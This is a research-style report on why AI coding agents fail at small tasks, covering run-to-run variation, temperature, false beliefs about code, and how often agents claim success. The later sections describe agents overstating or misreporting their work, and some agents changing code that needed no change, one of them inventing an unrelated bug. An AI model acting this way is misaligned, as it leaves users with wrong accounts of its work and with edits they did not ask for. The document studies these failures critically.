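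These crashes explain less of the 6 points than one might expect. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level removed most of the crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent started to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others did the calculation with Python's standard library. If an agent varied between these two approaches, its choice would determine whether it passed, but only on a machine with tight limits.

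The effect was smaller on the repair tasks of SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since reset its time, processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method, and its makers report fewer timeouts and errors.

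### How a small difference grows

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different token can change the rest of the text. In an agent, it can also change the commands the agent runs, and their output then changes the prompt further. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by a few tokens, but the agent gets a different list of customers to work on.

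Runs usually diverge almost immediately. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same SWE-bench task and found the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at a temperature of 1, the median was token 5, about 0.5% of the way through the run. At temperature 0, it was token 56. For Qwen3-32B in the same harness, the median moved from token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 to token 32 at 0. Removing the random draw delayed the split by a few dozen tokens in runs thousands of tokens long. They ran both models on their own servers with vLLM, the same serving program that Thinking Machines Lab modified, so batching is a likely cause of the splits at temperature 0.

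One example is Qwen3-32B's two runs on Django's Paginator task, one successful and one failed. Both were at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, the failed run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the successful one with "Let me check the Django source code". The failed run then looked only in the file presumed to contain the class, while the successful run searched the whole directory and read more of the surrounding code.

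Bjarnason and colleagues present this as one small difference that cascades into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but two runs can't establish it. The failed run had found the right file and could still have put the method in the right place, so a later choice may have mattered more than the wording at token 94. Continuing many runs from each of the two sentences and comparing the success rates would settle the question. An early split doesn't by itself explain a later failure, since hundreds of answers in the Feynman experiment diverged without any of the first differences being a mistake.

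### Twenty steps at 99%

A common calculation predicts that even a very accurate model will fail often once a task needs enough steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 20 steps all right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Over 100 steps, the chance is 37%.

The multiplication correctly gives the chance of a run without any mistakes, but an agent can make mistakes and still succeed. If a command fails because of a typo, the error message goes into the prompt and the agent can try again. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake falls to 0.5% per step, and 20 steps succeed 90% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten, they succeed 98% of the time. In 2025, Anthropic's tests missed the three server bugs partly because, in the company's words, Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

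The calculation also assumes that every step is equally risky and independent of the others. If so, tasks would get steadily harder as they got longer. But Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks found hardly any difference in difficulty between those that take a person two minutes and those that take thirty. Although human time is only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes, the finding fits badly with a fixed risk per step.

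Which mistakes an agent can notice matters more than how many it makes. In the query-limit case, raising the default limit to 20,000 produced no error message, and nothing in the following steps would have prompted the agent to return to it. One such mistake is enough to make a run fail, however many typing errors the agent repairs. An agent can also leave a detectable mistake in place. Any attempt to load the broken Paginator file would have exposed the error, but the failed run ended without repairing it.

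### Identical results can be identically wrong

Developers should not necessarily remove as much randomness as they can. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model at the temperature its makers recommend and at 0. The table gives the average share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in a single run.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Solved | Solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
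| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |

At the lower temperature, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, far more than the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points. Temperature made little or no difference for the other two models. A lower temperature therefore isn't always harmful, but it didn't bring a clear gain in any of the six pairings of model and harness.

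Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Another possible explanation is that low temperatures make the model worse. Hydari and Iqbal note that a model that always takes the most likely token can start repeating itself, and a model whose makers recommend a temperature of 1 may work badly far from that setting. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Developers also can't repeat the test on Anthropic's newest models, which don't accept a temperature of 0.

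Full determinism wouldn't make a model correct either. With the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, a model that gets a task wrong at temperature 0 would get it wrong the same way every time. Retrying, which helped DeepSWE-preview so much at a temperature of 1, would be useless, because a fully deterministic agent scores the same after five attempts as after one.

Repeatable runs are still useful for finding out what went wrong. A developer who can replay a failed run exactly can change one thing, such as an instruction in the harness, and know that any difference comes from that change. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixing the seed and recording tool outputs, because a web page or database can change between runs even if the seed stays the same. But the results are repeatable only when the prompt is identical. If the developer rewords the request or adds a line to a file that the agent reads,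 the model has a new input, and the developer can't predict its answer from the earlier run.

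## Why do tasks that look easy go wrong?

### Tasks that take a few minutes

The best evidence that agents handle small tasks well comes from METR's time-horizon tests. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of four minutes (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), meaning it failed about half the tasks that take people four minutes. Two years later, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a success rate of almost 100% on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and under 10% on tasks that take them more than about four hours.

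Newer models presumably do at least as well on the shortest tasks, but how close they come to 100% is hard to measure. METR publishes the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that finding the length for 99% success would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If a model succeeds 99% of the time and one task in a hundred has a broken test, the measured failure rate roughly doubles.

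METR's curve gives a rough estimate of how often an agent succeeds on short tasks. On this curve, the odds of success (successes per failure) rise by a fixed factor each time the task length halves. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers its tasks able to measure reliably, and an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The odds are then 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at four hours, so they double each time the length halves. At ten minutes they are 96 to 1, a success rate of about 99%.

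Records of real work show a much lower success rate. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of agents, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By that estimate, one in five of these tasks fails, while the curve predicts about one in a hundred. The workplace figures are rough. In its September data, for example, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether a session had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. But the classifier would have to be wrong very often to explain a gap this large.

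Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times skilled people who don't know the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who knows the work well is faster, by up to ten times in the highest estimate Naam mentions. A task that takes an insider ten minutes could then count as 100 minutes on METR's scale, and the agent in the example would succeed on 91% of such tasks. Even this generous correction explains less than half of the gap between 99% and 80%.

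### Same length, different work

The time a task takes a person predicts a model's average success rate, but it is a poor predictor of success on a particular task. On METR tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing serving code. Agents succeeded less than half as often at launching runs as at monitoring them, though launching might sound simpler to an outsider because it may take a single command. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

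Differences in task length probably explain only a little of this. Doubling the length of OpenAI's tasks lowered success only from 46% to 35%. If that trend held at every length, serving tasks would have to be almost 40 times as long as monitoring tasks to account for the drop from 79% to 25%. However, these rates come from tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, not from a fixed test, and OpenAI notes that the mix is changing.

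One explanation for the unevenness is that developers can train models most effectively on work that a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which include more open-ended work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This explanation fits failures in research judgment better than failures in serving code, because programs can check code. But serving code also has to fit into a large existing system, which an agent may not know enough about.

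### What a short request leaves out

People can keep a request short when the person receiving it already knows the project. METR points out that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. Its own tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so agents' near-perfect results on the four-minute ones don't show how they cope when a request leaves something out.

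A developer might ask an agent to "raise the search limit to 20,000" in the application from case r7419. That request leaves out the fact that the interface sets its own page size, whether the user wants 20,000 results on one screen or in pages, and how slow a search may become. Someone who had built the interface would know about the page size and could probably guess the rest. An agent starting a fresh session has to find these things out or make assumptions, and nothing in the request indicates that anything is missing.

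METR, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, says that automatic scoring tends to make its tasks less open-ended than real ones and to reduce the need for value judgments. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. An agent can therefore pass a test with work that the person who asked for it would reject.

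Current models have the same difficulty with real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Missing information doesn't seem to account for most failures on short tasks, though. Naam's estimate for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Even so, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is only 16 minutes.

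### Wrong beliefs about the code

Even when a request is clear, an agent can be wrong about the code it has to change. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in the reasoning that models write before they act. They ran four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench but harder.

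In one run, the code dealt with numbered email fields (ITEM1.EMAIL, ITEM2.EMAIL and so on). The agent wrote in its reasoning that the code already handled every such field, but it handled only the first two, and the agent submitted an incorrect patch (a set of changes to the code). The agent showed none of the usual warning signs, such as repeating the same action or skipping tests.

To count these mistakes, Wang and colleagues used a language model to split the reasoning into individual claims that evidence could confirm or refute. A second agent then checked each claim against the original code and the documentation of its libraries. It did not see the patch, the official solution or the test results, so it couldn't judge a claim by how the run had ended. The average run contained 191 claims, of which at least 9.6%, or about 18, were false.

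| What the claim was about | Share that was false |
|---|---|
| What the task requires | 5.5% |
| How the existing code behaves | 13.5% |
| Whether a proposed fix would work | 14.7% |

The agents were more than twice as likely to be wrong about the code as about the request. Most of their false claims misdescribed how real code behaves, and fewer referred to functions or files that don't exist. Mistakes about how code behaves are hard to catch because the program may still run and return a wrong result, whereas calling a missing function usually causes a crash.

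Most false claims did no harm. Of the runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained at least one, but the agent either corrected itself later or wrote a patch that didn't depend on the claim. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 led to a defect in the patch. But 127 of the 188 incorrect patches had at least one defect that Wang and colleagues traced to a false claim.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its actions, so a false claim and a defect could appear together without one causing the other. Wang and colleagues tested for a causal link by replaying the runs to just before submission and correcting the claim. The agent then repaired the linked defect in 89% of cases. But correcting every such claim solved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour. False beliefs about the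 code are thus a common cause of defects, but seldom the only thing wrong with a patch.

These tasks are larger than a typical quick request, and the four models are not the strongest available. Wang and colleagues couldn't include most commercial models because they usually don't show their full reasoning. The same kind of mistake can still easily affect a small edit, because the agent may need to know much more than it has to write. Changing the default limit to 20,000 in r7419 took very little code, but whether it would work depended on how the interface called the service.

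### Different words, same meaning

Rewording a request can also lower an agent's chance of success. In reliability tests at Princeton, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, then divided the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.75. Most models coped well with the study's simulated tool failures, but *New Paper*, a summary of the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports that performance "drops substantially" when instructions are paraphrased.

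Random variation between runs should turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures, so it can't by itself explain why the average score drops when the instructions are paraphrased. The original wording must have had some advantage. Benchmark instructions are written carefully, and a paraphrase may lose a detail that seemed unimportant. The original wording may also have been in some models' training data. The average score alone doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

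Sensitivity to wording varied considerably between models, and the newest ones were only slightly and inconsistently better. The size of the drop, like the study's consistency scores, may not apply to coding.

### When the right change is no change

The smallest coding task is one where the code is already correct and the agent should leave it alone. Such tasks are common in software maintenance because people report bugs that someone else has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an older estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

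The group, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the official fix to each project, and then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent passed if it left the working code unchanged, which the researchers call abstaining. It could still add tests or edit comments and documentation. The fix was in the project's most recent commit (a saved set of changes), so the agent could have found it by checking the project's history.

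Five models, each in its maker's own harness, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex, abstained at most 67% of the time. An earlier account of the experiment from the researchers' own lab, ETH SRI Lab, reports lower abstention rates of about 50% for GLM-5 and the Claude models and below 30% for most others. The difference may be due to the mix of tasks, since the earlier version used 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer and less well-known projects.

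In one of the laboratory's examples, GPT-5.4 mini received a report about the part of Django that opens a PostgreSQL command line. It edited that code immediately, ran the relevant test only afterward, and still submitted its change. In another example, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported problem, but it then invented a bug in an unrelated part of the code and changed that code to fix it.

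Gloaguen and colleagues examined how Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved when the bug it was asked to fix was already gone. The agent had checked the project's history in 64% of the runs where it correctly left the code unchanged, compared with 31% of the runs where it made unnecessary changes. It had tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49% of the successful runs and 30% of the others. In about a quarter of the runs with unnecessary changes, it had explicitly recognised that the bug was gone but changed the code anyway.

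### Permission to do nothing

The group then varied the instructions given with the bug report. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
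| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

When a developer gives a coding agent a bug report, the request to edit the code adds almost nothing, but it cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 24 points. This is the closest thing here to a test of wording on coding tasks, although the request pushes the agent towards making a change.

When told to reproduce the bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that it was gone in 79.5% of runs, up from 68% without that instruction. But the agent left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, so in at least 14% it recognised that there was nothing to fix and edited the code anyway. When also told that it could report this and stop, it noticed about as often (81%) and nearly always left the code alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the agent that doing nothing was acceptable.

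Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high didn't have this effect. It improved the model's rate by about four points, which is within the margin of error. The extra instruction also didn't make the agents worse at repairing real bugs. On the original, unfixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.0% with the bug report alone and 72.5% when also told it could do nothing.

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the habit to training, which consists mostly of tasks that require a change and rewards the model for producing one. This explanation is plausible and fits the strong effect of the extra instruction, but they didn't test it by training a model differently.

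The instruction causes problems when an earlier fix is wrong. Researchers took 150 tasks and replaced the official fix with a weaker model's failed attempt, so leaving the code alone was now a mistake.

| Share of runs that left the code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix, bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Wrong fix, bug report alone | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Correct fix, permission to do nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |
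| Wrong fix, permission to do nothing | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Both models left wrong fixes alone at least as often as correct ones, whether or not they were told they could do nothing. An agent that checked the earlier fix properly would usually leave correct fixes alone and replace wrong ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the 150 tasks with wrong fixes were harder than average, and the two models solved only about a quarter of them without the earlier attempt. With the wrong fix in place and only the bug report as a prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% and GPT-5.4 mini 5.3%. When the models were also told they could do nothing, these rates fell to 6.0% and 2.9%. The agents seem to have treated the presence of a fix as evidence that it worked.

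## Are the failures random or systematic, and do better models avoid them?

When an agent fails at a small task, the easiest response is to run it again, but this helps only if the failure was random, meaning that most other runs would have gone better. An example of a systematic failure is an agent that never looks beyond the service's code, so it raises the default limit in every run and the interface always shows 100 results.

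Researchers can't tell from a single failure whether it is random or systematic, so they need repeated runs and a way to divide the failures between the two.

### Dividing the failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical method to split models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers over many attempts. Variance is how far the individual attempts stray from that average.

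Suppose an agent passes a test with probability p, and each run scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average score is p, which is 1 − p short of a perfect score. The method squares this gap to get the bias term, (1 − p)². The variance term is p(1 − p), the same quantity that underlies outcome consistency. The two terms add up to (1 − p)(1 − p + p) = 1 − p, which is the failure rate, so variance makes up a share p of the failures.

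| Success rate | Failure rate | Bias | Variance | Variance as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% | 99% |

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, 90% of the remaining error is variance. When the agent fails, the failure looks absurd to a developer who has seen it do the same job nine times. If the agent improves to 99%, failures become much rarer but look even stranger.

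For a whole set of tasks, the method divides the total variance by the total error. With pass-or-fail results, this share is the chance that a task succeeds when retried after a randomly chosen failed run. Agents A and B both solve 60% of their tasks, but the share is 0 for A, which always fails the same four tasks, and 60% for B.

Real agents' failures are partly random and partly systematic. GLM-5.1 failed 44 times in five runs on the 32 test points of AgentLens. For each failure, another run of the same point succeeded 47% of the time on average, and only five of the failures were on the one point the model never passed. More of the failures on SWE-bench Verified were systematic. Judging by the pass@5 scores, about 72% of DeepSWE-preview's failures in R2E-Gym would be on tasks it failed all five times. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figure is about 65%.

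Failure can be systematic in this sense even if the agent makes a different mistake each time. An agent that breaks a program in a different way in each of ten runs has a success rate of 0, so all of its error counts as bias in the pass-or-fail calculation.

### Thirty attempts at each question

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests (GPQA for science and MMLU for general knowledge), an AI safety set, and the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

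On the coding tasks, each of a project's tests was scored separately. An agent that passes one test in half of its runs and a different test in the other half therefore shows a lot of variance, even if it never solves the task. A high variance share on these tasks doesn't guarantee that a retry would solve the whole task.

Their clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that take longer tend to be harder, so they also split the 30 attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves scored about the same, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half. On the coding tasks, this means the shorter runs tended to pass and fail the same tests each time, like agent A, while the results of the longer runs were more scattered, like agent B's.

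*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the multiple-choice results. A long argument can justify more of the listed answers than a short one, which may justify only one or two. The variation in answers would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. Coding tasks don't list possible answers, but many bugs have several plausible fixes, so the objection may apply to them too.

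Longer reasoning may not cause the inconsistent results. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning allowance, accuracy rose, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A developer therefore has little reason to cut an agent's reasoning short. An unusually long run on a small request is probably better treated as a warning sign, because the result is less predictable.

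They also averaged o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question over groups of up to 32 attempts. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but bias, meaning the errors o4-mini made consistently, didn't change.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose with size, although that trend was noisy.

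The result for easy questions need not contradict the table above, where the share of variance rises as the agent improves, because the table describes a single task. A group of easy questions can include a few that a model gets wrong every time. As models get larger, the occasional slips on the other questions disappear, and these consistent errors make up more of the remaining errors. Some of them may actually be mistakes in the answer keys, which Hägele and colleagues assume are correct.

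RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the study's use of "incoherent" to mean a high share of variance. By that definition, a nearly perfect model whose few errors are random would be highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would be coherent. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the share of variance fell as model size increased in four of five difficulty groups.

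In the discussion under that post, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead. In a longer reply, the research team defends the link between longer tasks and random errors as "extremely robust" but calls the relationship with model size complex. The dispute changes little for small tasks, because both sides accept that larger models became more consistent on easy questions. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, not code.

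### An expense claim, three times

Both kinds of failure appear in one task from *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate business software through a web browser. The agent has to approve an expense claim in one program, enter and pay the bill in another, and record the finished job in a third. Its score is the weighted share of checks that the result passes. Three models each tried the task three times, always from the same starting state.

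| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second run | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third run | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Qwen's third run looks like a random failure, since the model had nearly finished the task twice before. Shi and colleagues suggest from Doubao's scores that it has a "deterministic failure mode", but three runs are too few to establish that. An agent with a one-in-three chance of a good run would have three bad runs in a row about 30% of the time, and Gemini's record looked the same as Doubao's until its third attempt.

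None of the nine runs completed the whole task, so only the benchmark's partial scores show the differences between them. Across the whole benchmark, too, attempts differ mainly in partial credit. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the average partial score of four models by about 8 points, but even the strongest model finished fewer than 4% of the tasks in a single attempt.

Shi and colleagues trace the variation to early choices, such as which program to open first or whether to repeat an operation that failed. An agent that chooses badly may run out of steps before it can recover. Variation was greatest on complex tasks involving several programs and least on simple operations in one program. This fits the results of Hägele and colleagues, but most of the benchmark's tasks take more than 100 steps, far more than a quick code edit needs.

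Another of its tasks, in which the agent has to add a company as a customer in an accounting program, shows where a systematic failure can come from. If the agent enters a contact person's name along with the company's name, the program creates an individual customer instead and gives no error message. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all registered the wrong type of customer. In Opus 4.6's run, the invoices and the payment were then attached to the wrong customer, and the model lost about 30% of the points because of the mistake.

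Shi and colleagues list only one result per model for this task, so it isn't clear whether each model would repeat the mistake. But three models made the same mistake, so the form is a more likely cause than chance. Three other models registered the company correctly, so switching models might help where a retry would not. The line with pageSize=100 in case r7419 is a similar trap.

### Has reliability improved?

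Princeton's reliability tracker covers 24 months of model releases and shows reliability rising more slowly than accuracy. The models the group added for the final version of its study were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. They were also slightly more reliable on tau-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

For the tracker's reliability score, Rabanser and colleagues average three scores: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which reflects how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency is an average of three more scores, for the outcome, the steps taken and the resources used. Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, therefore makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent that solves a task every time still loses points if it takes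 different steps and uses different amounts of resources. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so that third of the score had little room to rise.

A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommends the study but questions giving the twelve measures equal weight. It also raises the possibility that some of them are correlated, in which case the total would count the same property twice.

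The tracker's figures for outcome consistency allow a more direct answer. Outcome consistency is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) over the tasks, so subtracting it from 1 and dividing by 4 gives the variance. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects for the small number of runs per task. The result is the expected number of failures that one more attempt would fix. The table shows it for four of the 15 agents, assuming the site weights its two benchmarks the same way for accuracy and consistency.

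| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Failures per 100 runs | Failures that another run would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 83 | 6 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 50 | 14 |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 29 | 9 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 20 | 5 |

For each of the 15 agents, another run would fix between 8% and 31% of the failures. Most failures on these two benchmarks were therefore systematic, even for the best agents. The four most accurate agents had four to six random failures per 100 runs, while the other eleven had six to 14. Some of this difference arises because the best agents failed less often overall, but developers still benefit from it.

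The tracker's slow trend is compatible with the finding that larger models are steadier on easy questions, because GAIA and tau-bench contain many tasks that are hard for agents, and the tracker's total score includes properties unrelated to whether a retry would succeed. We can't conclude much about the newest models from either result, since the tracker did not yet include even Claude Opus 4.8.

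### Steadier scores for a stronger model

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on code. Its agents build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests, and a second agent tests the application in a browser after every request. To reflect that a user who gets a poor result may give up, the score multiplies the accuracy on each request by the lowest accuracy on any earlier one, then averages the results. An unlucky early mistake can therefore lower the score a lot. An application with half marks on the first request and full marks on the rest scores 0.50, but if the half marks come on the last request instead, it scores 0.95.

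They ran seven models three times each.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The two strongest models also varied the least between runs, although Haiku 4.5 varied less than the much stronger Opus 4.8. Nukrai and colleagues caution that three runs give only a coarse estimate of the spread. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 really varied by the same amount, a gap in spread as large as the one observed would still appear in about 6% of such comparisons, and picking out the steadiest of seven models makes a lucky result more likely. The spread is for the average over 32 applications, and results on a single request can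 vary much more.

Strong models seem able to pass almost every test in the benchmark. The five strongest had 13 runs between them, and every test passed in at least two of those runs, though a single model could still fail a particular test every time.

Better models also fail in different ways. Nukrai and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, classify four models' failed tests by cause. The table combines these classifications with each model's failure rate.

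| Share of all tests | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed for any reason | 8.4% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Failed because the application crashed or didn't build | 0.2% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Failed because a value was wrong | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Fable 5's applications almost never crashed, but they contained wrong values about as often as Opus 4.8's did. A wrong value is the kind of mistake that left the page size unchanged in r7419.

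## How often do coding agents claim success they have not achieved?

Rates of false success claims measured in 2026 range from about 2% to 76%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some examined ordinary work reports, others looked only at failed tasks, and one group counted only the most serious cases.

### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues provide the best estimate for everyday work. They drew 500 sessions at random from the SWE-chat collection and picked one complete work report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, which left 435. One researcher checked each report against the preceding conversation and tool output, and a second verified the judgments. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

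In 409 of these reports, Yang and colleagues could classify 2,356 claims, and 484 of them, about one in five, were unfaithful. The researchers don't state this share, but it follows from the accuracy figures for an automated detector they tested on the reports. The reports contained an average of almost six classifiable claims each. If every claim had the same one-in-five chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others, about 73% of the reports would have contained at least one unfaithful claim.

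The real figure was only half that, so the unfaithful claims must have been concentrated in a minority of the reports. Of the 162 affected reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Some concentration is expected, because long reports contain more claims than short ones.

Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a result for their sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection. In a sample of this size, chance alone could move the figure by four or five percentage points. Sessions that went badly may also be underrepresented, because abandoned sessions may have left no log.

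The 37% includes reports with a wrong file count or a wrong explanation of a bug, even if the code works. The share of reports that overstated success must be lower, but Yang and colleagues didn't break the 435 reports down by type.

### A real edit that doesn't do the job

The breakdown by type of false claim covers the 339 claims that could be classified, out of those that users had challenged and agents had admitted were false. A few claims belong to two types, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

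| What is wrong with the claim | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overstates success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although the page still had its old text fields |
| It misreports an action, a number or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line of output showing only that a code checker had run |
| It gives a wrong or unproven technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | One audio component causes the silence, although no test had singled it out |
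| It credits work or evidence to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | A fix is part of a set of changes that had been final for over an hour when the agent wrote the fix |

Claims in the largest group take three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent described work as complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under conditions that the code didn't handle, as in the query-limit case. In 56, it treated an edit or a narrow test as proof of a wider result, as with the plugin that passed a test against a mock client and then hung.

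One user reported that a program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist before anything used them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine split its database commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did, so it never created a table. The agent found this only when it re-examined the routine after the user complained.

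In another case, r6748, a user wanted the agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request drew on the contributor's copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main project under a different branch name, so the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had not invented any of its steps or the test results.

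Reports of edits that never happened are much rarer in this set. The agent misstated whether or when it had done something, or what that action had changed, in only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%). In r7024, for example, it said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had only imported the tooltip's code without adding the tooltip.

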